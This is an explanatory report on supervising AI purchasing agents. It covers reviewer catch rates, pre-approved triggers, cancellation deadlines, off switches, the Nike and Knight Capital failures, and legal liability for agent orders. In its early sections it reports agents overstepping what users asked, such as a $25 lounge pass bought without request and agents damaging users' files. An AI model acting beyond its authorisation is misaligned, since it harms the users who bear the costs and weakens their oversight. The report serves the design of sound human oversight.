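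Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily make people more careful later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first wrote standing rules for spending, deleting and similar actions.

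Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, so few resulted from the rules alone. For 81% of the rules, participants chose "ask me", which returned the decision to them during the day, and they then usually said yes. Writing a rule may have made them feel that the checking was already done, although Yan did not test that explanation. Participants felt equally in control whichever arrangement they used.

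Outside experiments, some users stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that failures of human review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. A company could therefore be wrong to treat its buyers' steady approvals as evidence that an agent is reliable and raise the agent's limits.

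The earlier calculation of when a review is worth its cost assumed that reviewers catch 60% of wrong orders. If they catch only 13.6%, the threshold in an ordinary week rises from about $11,100 to about $49,000. At 5%, it rises to about $133,000, and reviewing the pump maker's $72,000 order would no longer be worth the cost (all figures are illustrative). Buyers checking purchase orders may do much better than testers clicking through programming commands, but a company that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate has no good reason to assume 60%.

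### Rare, large errors

The field experiments measure average profit over periods from two weeks to a year. Oversight is also meant to prevent occasional disasters, and an average can easily miss that benefit. For illustration, if one order in 10,000 would cause a $400,000 loss and reviewers stopped half of these orders, review would save an average of $20 per order. But a trial with 1,000 orders would have less than a one in ten chance of including one of these orders.

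The decisions in these trials also could do only limited harm. An unsold spare part takes up shelf space, and Zalando's software cannot discount by more than 70% or change prices too sharply from week to week. Standard statistical methods can also hide extreme cases. In one check on their results, Kesavan and colleagues left out the most extreme 2% of observations. Leaving these out is sensible for studying everyday profit, but they could include the cases that matter most for oversight.

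Automated systems sometimes make large errors. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions a textbook that pricing algorithms listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01. The second error cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost any reviewer would have noticed these prices, but a simple price limit would also have stopped them. By contrast, the pump maker's order had a normal quantity, a permitted price and an approved supplier. Nobody has shown how often an experienced buyer would catch an error like that.

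### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company could measure this directly by adapting Anthropic's method. It would add fake, incorrect orders to its buyers' approval queue and block any approved ones from reaching a supplier. The buyers would know that such tests took place, but not when. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

Some of the planted errors should look strange and others ordinary, such as a false delay, a shorter warranty or a substitute part that doesn't quite fit. Buyers would need to be able to check records and phone suppliers as usual. The company would randomly assign them to approve each order, respond to alarms or review a daily batch, and would randomise when each error appeared. For each arrangement, it would record how many errors buyers caught, whether they caught them before a supplier would have confirmed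 the order, and how many good orders they blocked. Some sessions should imitate a disruption, with many requests at once and less time for each.

The planted errors would have to be rare, because a reviewer who finds one every hour stays unusually alert. Estimating a catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 errors. At one error in every 200 orders, that means 20,000 orders for each of the three arrangements, or 60,000 in total. Forty buyers who each handled 50 orders a day would need 30 working days, and somewhat longer if individual buyers differed a lot. A large retailer or manufacturer could manage this, but smaller firms would have to run the test together.

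Such a study would measure how well people catch dangerous orders but not how often agents produce them. To estimate that, companies would have to pool their records of serious purchasing errors, including the ones that somebody stopped in time.

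## Do rules written in advance fit the crisis, and can people stop them in time?

Aid agencies were pre-approving disaster responses before language-model agents existed. A flood forecast may give a few days' notice, while raising emergency money can take weeks. The United Nations and the Red Cross therefore agree on the trigger, the actions and the money beforehand, an approach called anticipatory action. People, not AI agents, run these schemes, but purchasing departments face the same question of whether a rule written in advance will suit the crisis when it comes.

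### Who agrees the trigger

*Scaling Up Anticipatory Action* (2020), from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, describes three elements of anticipatory action: a forecast with decision rules, agreed action plans and arranged finance. Once the forecast passes the threshold, releasing the money is "the default decision". Anyone who wants to hold it back has to object, whereas in an ordinary appeal the people who want to spend money have to persuade others.

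According to *What is anticipatory action?*, specialists at the Centre for Humanitarian Data assess the forecasts, check the models and design the triggers for the UN's frameworks. The head of UN relief then endorses each framework, initially for two years, according to the UN's emergency fund (CERF, 2024). When a trigger is reached, the fund automatically allocates money to projects it has already approved. In November 2024, it had $108.2 million set aside for these allocations.

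The Red Cross equivalent is an early action protocol, which specifies what will be done, by whom and with what resources. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Section 5: Plan Development* explains that a committee must validate a protocol before the national society can draw on the emergency fund. In both systems, the people who write a rule cannot release money under it on their own authority. The UN's two-year term also means that someone must review the rule again, whereas the pump maker's rule has no expiry date.

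Someone still has to decide how severe a risk must be to trigger action. Mongolia already had an annual map of the risk of dzud, a winter so harsh that livestock die in large numbers. The Red Cross set its trigger by defining which readings on the map counted as extreme, according to the Anticipation Hub, a platform for people who work on these schemes. Experts on winter weather produced the map, but choosing the cut-off was a decision about when to spend money.

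### False alarms and missed ones

To weigh the two errors, suppose that moving families and animals out of a valley costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of damage if the flood comes. Acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above $1 million ÷ $4 million, or 25%. The rule can therefore be a good one even though, at a forecast of exactly 25%, three out of four activations will be unnecessary.

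An organisation that wants to avoid embarrassment might wait for a 60% forecast instead. If it ignores 20 warnings that each carry a 40% chance of a flood, it saves $20 million but can expect $32 million of damage that it could have prevented (all figures are illustrative).

The same reasoning partly supports the purchase by the pump maker's agent. Buying from the backup supplier cost $12,000 more than the contract price, while running out of chips would have cost $50,000 in stopped production (figures again illustrative). Leaving aside the warranty, the purchase was worthwhile if there was at least a 24% chance that the delay was real. One unconfirmed record might have been enough to justify buying chips, but it did not justify buying them on worse terms.

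False alarms cost more than this sum suggests when money is limited. The *Pilot phase Review* (2025) by the IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, covers a simplified version of the Red Cross protocols and lists false activation rates among the risks to the scheme's finances. The IFRC caps the budget of each simplified protocol, and the review finds that the funding is not enough for more extreme events. The cap limits the fund's losses from a bad rule, but it restricts spending most in the worst disasters.

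Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed and interviewed practitioners and identified three trade-offs in designing such systems. More confidence usually means less time to act, more accuracy usually means a more complicated rule, and a rule that people can adapt is harder to apply consistently. They also distinguish two ways a forecast can fail. An event forecast at 70% should fail to occur three times in ten, and a fund can budget for that. But the model may be faulty, so that the 70% is itself wrong. The pump maker's duplicated record is the second kind of failure, since nobody had estimated how often the data feed would report a delay that didn't exist.

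### When the storm doesn't match the rule

The Red Cross Red Crescent's *FbF Practitioners Manual* (FbF stands for forecast-based financing) says that, ideally, nobody has anything left to decide once the trigger is reached. The Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm 'Chalane'* describes a case in which people still had to decide. In December 2020, three days before the storm was due to reach land, forecasters expected winds slightly below the trigger in the Mozambique Red Cross's protocol. After long consultations with the Mozambican and French weather services, the Red Cross and its partners activated the plan anyway in one district.

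An agent following the written rule would have done nothing. We can't tell from one storm which choice was better, because acting just below a threshold will sometimes help and sometimes waste money. Escalation rules usually send a decision to a person when an agent would otherwise do too much, but companies often don't plan for cases where it would do too little. The pump maker's rule, for example, has no way to bring in a person when the main supplier reports a nine-day delay but everyone in the industry expects it to last a month.

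A crisis can also be far larger than anyone planned for, so a rule may trigger correctly but allow only actions that are too small to help much. If a fire stopped the pump maker's main supplier for four months, the largest order the rule allows would cover only about six weeks (illustrative figures).

When a forecast gives enough notice, organisers can plan how to stop a response as well as how to start it. They divide the response into stages, put the cheap and reversible steps first, and check a newer forecast before each later stage, halting if the threat has faded. The order of the steps matters as much as the power to stop, because volunteers can drive relief goods back to a warehouse but nobody can reclaim cash that families have already spent. The pump maker could stage its purchase too. On the first report of a delay, the agent might buy 2,000 chips, enough for two weeks, and buy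 the other 4,000 only after the main supplier confirms the delay (illustrative figures).

### Nike's factories made what they were told to make

Nike's supply planning failed in 2000 without a disaster to trigger it. The company had begun installing software from i2 Technologies in 1999 to predict demand and plan what each factory should produce. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, which draws on shareholders' court filings, the programs for predicting demand and planning production followed different business rules and stored data in different formats. The system ignored some orders and duplicated others. Factories in Asia received far too many orders for the Air Garnett basketball shoe, while orders for Air Jordans went missing.

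The factories carried out the orders they received. Nike ended up with 5 million pairs of spring styles for which it had no orders, while popular models ran short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*.

People were involved throughout, with about 200 planners using the system, but it deleted ordering data six to eight weeks after entry, so they could not look up what they had asked each factory to make. A separate record of every order sent would have let them compare the orders with what they had intended. The people overseeing an agent need the same kind of record, stored where the agent cannot alter it.

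Nike told CIO that it had fixed the problems by November 2000. But its manufacturing cycle took nine months, and the repair did not affect shoes already in production. In Nike's *Form 8-K* (2001), a notice to investors dated three months later, the company cut its forecast of quarterly earnings from $0.50–$0.55 a share to $0.34–$0.38. Its next quarterly report, Nike's *Form 10-Q* (2001), showed net income down 33% and US footwear revenue down 15%. Nike also blamed weak demand for its mid-priced shoes and a weak euro, so the software does not explain the whole fall. Nike expected to keep selling off the surplus into the second half of 2001, as much as a year after the repair.

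### Twenty sensible rules and one backup supplier

Nike's orders were wrong individually, but orders that are each reasonable can also be impossible to fill together. Suppose 20 firms buy chips from the pump maker's main supplier, have copied the pump maker's contingency rule, and have approved the same backup supplier, which has 40,000 chips to spare. When the main supplier reports a long delay, the firms' 20 agents each order 6,000 chips within minutes, for a total of 120,000.

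If the backup supplier serves customers in order of arrival, six firms get everything they asked for, a seventh gets 4,000 chips and 13 get nothing. If it shares the chips in proportion to the orders, each firm gets 2,000 (all figures are illustrative). Each company may have tested its rule and found no fault, because the fault appears only when the others act too.

The Red Cross has a similar problem with money, because a drought can affect several countries in one season and set off several protocols that draw on one fund. *Financing the Forecast-based Early Action Protocols* models the risk that the fund will run out and tests how that risk changes when triggers tend to occur together. A company could similarly ask its backup supplier how many other customers are counting on the same stock.

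*Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of the Taiwanese company Team Group expects the worst of the memory-chip shortage to last through mid-2027, with supply unlikely to catch up with demand before late 2028.

### Why buyers ask for more than they need

Rationing gives every buyer a reason to order more than it needs. If the pump maker expects to receive a third of what it orders, it can order 18,000 chips to get 6,000. If no other firm does this, it receives about 5,450. If all 20 firms do it, orders reach 360,000 and each firm still gets 2,000.

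A firm that sticks to its limit does worst. In an illustrative case, if the other 19 firms order 18,000 chips each and the pump maker's agent stays within its cap of 6,000, the pump maker gets about 690. The kind of cap that steadied the agents in the beer game, where each stage had only one customer, can therefore hurt a company that competes for rationed goods.

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) proves that it can be rational for retailers to exaggerate their orders. In its model, several identical retailers order from one manufacturer before anyone knows how much it can produce. If output falls short of the total ordered, the manufacturer divides it in proportion to the orders.

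With unlimited supply, a retailer would choose the order quantity at which the expected cost of having one unit too many equals the expected cost of having one too few. If each missing unit costs $9 and each leftover unit costs $1, it should order enough to cover demand nine times out of ten. The chance of rationing gives the retailer a reason to order slightly more. If supply turns out to be sufficient, the increase costs it almost nothing, because the two expected costs balance at that point. If supply falls short, the larger order secures a bigger share of goods that the retailer needs. Every retailer has the same reason to increase its order, so all of them order more than they would if supply were unlimited.

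Timing makes the surge worse. Lee and colleagues compared N firms that each order once every R periods. If each firm's demand per period has an average of m and a variance of σ², the variance of the supplier's total orders per period is

- Nσ² + m²N(R − 1) if the firms order at random times
- Nσ² + m²N²(R − 1) if they all order in the same period

When 20 firms order together, the part of the variance that comes from timing is 20 times as large. Lee and colleagues considered factories that ran their planning software monthly, so that some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. A shared trigger also makes firms order together, even without a schedule.

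Evidence from real purchasing agrees with the theory, though the size of the effect varies. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* analyses 1,370 days of transactions for 3,251 products at 73 stores with a single supplier. Scarcity at the supplier led stores to build up stock at the same time, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. Older cases look more dramatic. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), a companion article for managers by Lee and colleagues, describes computer makers in the 1980s that feared a shortage of memory chips, placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed a popular laser printer, orders surged. Many resellers cancelled once the rationing ended, and the excess stock and capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

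People did all of this with telephones and fax machines. Agents could do it faster, but they could also be easier to restrain, because a company can forbid its agent to place duplicate orders and can check the log afterwards.

Suppliers can also discourage inflated orders. Lee and colleagues recommend sharing out scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that a buyer gains nothing by ordering more than it needs. Under this rule, the pump maker would have no claim on its backup supplier's stock, because it has never bought anything there. Buying a few hundred chips from the backup every month would have given it a claim on some of the stock and brought the shorter warranty to someone's attention before the emergency.

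Another remedy restricts changes to an order. In one common contract, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery and may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that. The buyer is then bound by it. A forecast of 6,000 chips could rise to 8,970 at most. Lee and colleagues also say that generous cancellation policies encourage phantom orders. But free cancellation also lets a company undo its agent's mistakes, and suppliers have the most reason to withdraw it during a shortage.

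### Time to notice, decide and undo

Whether a person can stop an action depends on how long three things take: noticing the problem, deciding what to do, and the action becoming final. Stopping it is possible only if

time to notice + time to decide < time until the action is final

The pump maker's agent sends its order at 02:00, and the backup supplier allows free cancellation until 05:00 (all times are illustrative). A planner arrives at 08:00, sees the order and needs half an hour to phone the main supplier and learn that there is no delay. The company therefore takes six and a half hours to notice the order and decide what to do, but it has only three hours to cancel for free. The company's policy may say that people supervise the agent by exception, but nobody checks this order before the free cancellation period ends.

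The deadline passes three hours before the planner's day begins, while nobody is looking at the dashboard, so neither a better dashboard nor a faster planner would help. The company has to change one of the three periods, which it can do in several ways.

| Remedy | On the pump maker's night (illustrative) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The order waits until the planner has checked it at 08:30 | Another customer may buy the chips first |
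| On-call staff | A phone alert at 02:00 leaves three hours to check and cancel | The main supplier's office may be closed, and frequent alerts teach people to ignore them |
| Longer cancellation rights | Free cancellation lasts until 10:00 | The supplier may charge for this, or refuse in a shortage |
| Automatic pause | Software holds the order until a second source confirms the delay | It can also hold a good order, and it checks only what somebody thought to check |

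Delayed release works like the notice periods discussed earlier. At the illustrative 5% chance each hour that another customer buys the chips, waiting until 08:30 would mean losing them more than a quarter of the time.

The value of a longer cancellation period is easier to estimate. On the earlier illustrative assumptions, reviewing this order saves about $1,300 on average. It would therefore be worth paying the supplier 1% of the $72,000 ($720) for the right to cancel after a morning review, but not 2% ($1,440). If the reviewer catches far fewer errors than assumed, even 1% is too much.

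A company like this may do best to write the cancellation deadline into the rule. The agent could buy alone at night only if the company can cancel free of charge until at least 10:00. Any other order would go to someone on call. The agent could still act quickly where a mistake is cheap to undo, and the night-time calls would be rare enough for people to take them seriously.

A company can test its human oversight with a drill. Someone simulates a delay at two in the morning, on a copy of the system that cannot reach suppliers, and records when a person first notices it, when they decide what to do, and whether a cancellation would have arrived in time. The drill will probably reveal problems that aren't in any policy document, such as an on-call phone left in a desk drawer.

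### What switching an agent off leaves behind

An off switch stops only future orders. Of those already under way, some may still be drafts, while others may be awaiting a supplier's reply, be binding contracts, or already have goods on a ship.

Stopping an agent is most awkward when it is partway through a job. To switch suppliers, an agent might cancel the main supplier's order and then place one with the backup. If somebody shuts it down between those two steps, the factory has no chips on order. Placing the new order first is safer, though the factory may have too many chips for a while. A company can also have the software finish or reverse certain groups of steps before it stops, as a bank's computer does with a transfer.

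Restarting the agent is also risky, because if it has lost its record of what it sent, it may send the same order again. Giving each order a unique number helps, provided the supplier's system rejects repeats. While the agent is off, a person or another system has to keep buying ordinary supplies. The pump maker could leave its simple reorder-point program running, which doesn't depend on the agent.

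The company should know in advance who may switch the agent off, where to find a current list of its open commitments, and which person takes over each one. Staff who aren't sure that switching it off is safe will hesitate while the agent keeps ordering.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of people failing to stop an automated system in time comes from the stock market. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from customers. Its software responded with millions of orders, and in about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The company lost over $460 million.

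According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight's order router still contained code that the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that stopped this code once it had filled a customer's order, and did not retest the code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old code. When that signal reached the eighth server, the old code started sending orders and did not stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

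Knight had time to notice the error before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it. But Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool did not display that limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders.

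Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. The firm had no written procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the losses worse.

Each trade became final almost immediately, so no one could have responded fast enough to undo it. But people could have disconnected the router without waiting to understand the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to do that.

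Knight also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Checks before the order leaves

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident in 2010, Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset total. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. Firms must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Because of a drafting error, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes"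 to comply.

Knight paid a $12 million fine in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The fine was small compared with Knight's loss, which had already given every other broker a strong reason to check its systems.

Several of the rule's ideas would suit companies that buy goods, although it does not apply to them. The check should sit at the last point before an order leaves the company, because a fault can arise after any earlier check. Knight had controls upstream of its router, but they did not help when the router failed. The limit should cover the total committed, including outstanding orders, and further orders should stop automatically when it is reached. A second person should also review changes to the software, a step the SEC thought could have prevented the whole event.

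Buyers of goods tend to have longer than share traders to notice a mistake, because a purchasing agent is unlikely to place millions of orders in a single morning and a supplier may query a strange one. But they tend to have fewer ways to undo the mistake once the deadline for stopping an order has passed. Knight could sell its unwanted shares within days, at a loss, because shares have a ready market, whereas a manufacturer with the wrong custom-made parts may find no buyer at any price.

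The market access rule would also have missed the pump maker's mistake. The order looked normal and the duplicate was in the delivery data, so a check for repeated orders would have found nothing. To catch the mistake, the company would have had to test the information that released the order as strictly as the order itself, by looking for duplicate records and checking the main supplier's system to see whether the chips had shipped.

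## The view that the business using the agent is responsible

Knight Capital's software made 4 million trades that nobody at the firm wanted, but they still counted as Knight's trades. Exchanges cancelled them in only a few of the stocks, and the firm bore the loss on the rest. Many lawyers and lawmakers would treat purchasing agents the same way. In their view, the business using the agent should pay when the agent acts badly, because the business chose it, set its limits and saves time whenever it acts without asking.

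They argue partly that the pump maker could have changed its trigger at any time, while its backup supplier received an ordinary order at an ordinary price. The supplier could not see the duplicated record or the trigger, so it could not correct them or charge extra for the risk.

The argument also depends on incentives. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions for an ordinary week, a company that bears the whole loss from wrong orders should review any order above about $11,100. If it could pass half of each loss to its suppliers, it would have a financial reason to review only orders above about $22,200. Orders between those amounts would go out unchecked, and the suppliers would bear half the loss from any that were wrong.

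Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for their software. In 2024, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot on its website had told a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

### Whose order was it?

The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), has written much of this view into its Model Law on Automated Contracting. It adopted the law in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. The pump maker therefore could not cancel its order just by showing that everyone was asleep. A court could still refuse to enforce the contract for another reason, such as a law that requires a human signature.

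Article 7 deals with attribution, which means determining whose action the agent's action legally counts as. The two sides may agree on a procedure for this. If they haven't, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists factors that can help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the pump maker's case, they all point to the pump maker.

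The factors may conflict when another company runs the agent. For example, a purchasing platform might pool the chip orders of ten manufacturers, choose the supplier and negotiate the price. The manufacturers would get the chips, but the platform would have most of the control. The guide does not rank the factors, so a judge would have to weigh them.

An unexpected result does not by itself stop an action from being attributed to the company. The company's surprise may still matter under other rules, such as the law of mistake or the optional Article 8, which covers orders that the seller should have realised were unintended. UNCITRAL's drafters avoided calling a system's output a "decision" because the word might imply that software has a will of its own.

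Attribution only identifies the pump maker as the buyer, and ordinary contract law determines what it owes. For illustration, if the pump maker refused the chips and the supplier resold them at $10 each, the supplier's basic claim would be for the $2 difference on each of the 6,000 chips, or $12,000, plus its costs. The claim could be larger if the supplier had plenty of chips and lost a sale it would otherwise have made.

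Under Article 10, a party that breaks a law cannot avoid the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law allows it. The guide extends this to breaking a contract. If the pump maker's agent had also cancelled the main supplier's order because of the false record, the company could not have used the automation as an excuse.

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and no country appears to have enacted this one. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of 1 September 2026 lists enactments of its older model laws but has no column for the 2024 text. The enactments in UNCITRAL's *Highlights from 2025 NLA Activities* (2026) are also of other model laws.

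*The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (Parliament of Mauritius, 2026) protects contracts between automated systems, using wording from a 2005 UN convention. It does not add an equivalent of Article 7, and it takes effect only when the government proclaims a date.

### The older American rules

The United States has similar rules. Every state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted a version of the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. UNCITRAL lists these state laws among those influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Under section 14 of the uniform act, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions. That would cover the pump maker's 2 a.m. order and an automatic confirmation from the supplier.

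Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat software as the person's tool. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

Neither statute has a provision on unexpected results like the Model Law's. The uniform act's drafters assumed that software would stay within its programming, but in their comments they anticipated programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions. They left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened. American courts had already held companies to their computers' mistakes. In 1972 a federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had reinstated after an accident.

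The results would probably be similar under the US statutes and the Model Law, but a company trading across borders cannot assume the same result in every country. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that differences between national laws hinder the use of AI for declarations in international supply chains.

### Why the software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control, as an employee or a broker does. Software cannot agree to anything, own money or appear as a defendant. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

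This matters when an order goes beyond what was authorised. If a human broker buys more than the client allowed and the client is not bound, the seller can often sue the broker for claiming authority the broker lacked. A seller has no such claim against a program, so the supplier might have nobody to sue if the pump maker could disown its agent's orders. That is a good reason to attribute the orders to the pump maker.

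### A limit the seller never saw

A business usually cannot use an internal spending limit to undo an order if the seller had no reason to know about the limit. For human employees, courts apply a doctrine called apparent authority. A company that makes someone its head of purchasing generally has to honour the orders that a head of purchasing would normally place, even if it had privately told that person to spend less. The doctrine doesn't fit software exactly, because software is not a legal agent. But courts usually interpret a message as a reasonable recipient would have understood it, which leads to much the same result.

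The pump maker's order was within all its limits, so the company has no such argument. Suppose instead that a fault disables the limit check and the agent orders 60,000 chips for $720,000 (illustrative figures). The backup supplier does not know about the $75,000 limit, so the limit alone would not release the pump maker from the order. It could help the pump maker if it had told the supplier during earlier talks that the factory used 1,000 chips a week, because the supplier should then have wondered why a new customer wanted more than a year's supply in one order.

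The purchasing team would probably lose Zhang's dispute over the price spike, because nothing suggests that the supplier knew of a limit stricter than the programmed tolerance.

A company that wants the limits on its agent to bind sellers has to tell the sellers about them. It could write into the supply agreement that orders above $75,000 need a named person's signature, or attach a signed mandate like the ones in Google's payments protocol. The main exception is the US government, whose limits on its contracting officers bind even suppliers who don't know about them.

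### When the harm reaches an outsider

The $400,000 recall is mostly the pump maker's own loss. But suppose a faulty chip makes a pump fail and the water ruins the stock of the shop next door. The shop's owner has no contract with the pump maker, so has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs.

The most detailed guidance for England and Wales is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce explains how existing law applies to new technology. Six barristers wrote the statement, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

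Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that the final version, published on 7 July 2026, does not bind the courts. It may still influence them. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised on the new statement, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concludes that England needs no special liability regime for AI because existing law can handle most cases. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility falls on people and companies.

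**Negligence** is the main claim available to someone without a contract. The shop's owner would have to show that the pump maker owed a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused damage of a foreseeable kind. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) gives examples of careless AI use, such as choosing an unsuitable tool or failing to test or supervise it.

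The pump maker did let a single unconfirmed record trigger an order. But the obvious danger of that mistake is buying too many chips, and a court might not connect it closely enough to a flooded shop. A better argument is that the company built a new supplier's chips into its pumps without testing them. The company would face that claim even if a careful human buyer had approved the chips.

In English law, a producer can be liable for a defective product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proof of carelessness. The act covers injuries and damage to private property, but not damage to business property. A homeowner with a ruined carpet might therefore have an easier claim than the shopkeeper. It would not matter in either case that an agent had bought the chip.

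**Vicarious liability.** Employers often have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains why the taskforce rejects extending this rule to software that does an employee's job. Vicarious liability makes one legal person pay for another's wrong, and software is not a legal person that can commit one. The pump maker could still be vicariously liable for an employee who misused the agent, for example by carelessly switching off a safety check.

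Replacing a human buyer with a software agent could make it harder for an injured outsider to win a claim, which supporters of business responsibility may dislike. If a human buyer makes a careless mistake that injures an outsider, the employer can be liable even though it trained and supervised the buyer well. If an agent makes the same mistake, the injured person generally has to find a person or company that was careless.

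**Non-delegable duties.** Some duties remain with an organisation even when it pays a competent contractor to perform them. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school authority could be responsible for a contractor's negligence during a pupil's swimming lesson. The taskforce added a discussion of these duties to its final statement. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that they are rare. The school had the pupil in its care, whereas the pump maker has no such relationship with the shop next door. The pump maker does owe its own workers a non-delegable duty to take care of their safety, and it could not hand that duty to the system maker by buying an agent.

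### California removes one defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under the law, the person suing still has to prove a claim. The defendant can still dispute whether the AI caused the damage or whether anyone could have foreseen it, and can argue that somebody else was partly at fault. If the flooded shop were in California, the pump maker could not defend itself by saying that its agent chose the chips on its own, but it could blame the supplier that made them or show that the pump failed for some other reason.

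A business cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted by itself, but its argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do may be evidence about foreseeability. The distinction may be hard to apply because the same facts could support both arguments. A company that had seen several strange orders in testing would have trouble making the second argument honestly.

The law also defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A language-model agent easily fits this definition. A program that only compares a stock count with a reorder point of 4,495 may not, but its owner could hardly blame the program under ordinary negligence law either.

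### Sanctions, where good faith may not be enough

US sanctions prohibit Americans and American companies from dealing with certain countries, companies and people. Civil liability is strict, so the Treasury can penalise a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that a transaction was forbidden. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

In July 2020 Amazon paid $134,523 to settle apparent sanctions violations that it had reported to the Treasury. Its automated screening had missed orders from Crimea, Iran and Syria, and orders connected with embassies of sanctioned countries. The software did not recognise an address in "Yalta, Krimea", because it looked for neither the city nor that spelling of Crimea. In several hundred cases it missed correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the sanctions list. The goods and services were worth about $269,000, but the maximum penalty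 was more than $1 billion.

Fault still affects the size of a penalty. The Treasury's guidelines base the starting amount on the value of the transaction, whether the case is egregious, and whether the company reported it voluntarily. Officials then adjust that amount for factors such as the quality of the company's compliance programme. Suppose the pump maker is American and its backup supplier turns out to be under sanctions. The table shows where the calculation would start for the $72,000 order (illustrative), using the 2025 maximum.

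| Seriousness | Company reports it first | Company does not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $36,000 | $100,000 |
| Egregious | $188,850 | $377,700 |

A pre-authorised action can breach sanctions even if someone checked the backup supplier when adding it to the approved list, because a sanctioned person could buy the supplier a month later. Sanctions generally apply to a company if sanctioned people own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not on the sanctions list. The pump maker's rule has no expiry date, so its agent could buy from that supplier years after the last check. The pump maker would have to screen the supplier and its owners shortly before each order.

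### What an importer has to check

American customs law is more forgiving of honest mistakes. An importer must use reasonable care when it tells the government what the goods are, what they are worth and where they come from. It owes the correct duty even if it took that care, but a penalty for a false statement requires at least negligence. Once the government shows that the statement was false, the importer must prove that it was not negligent.

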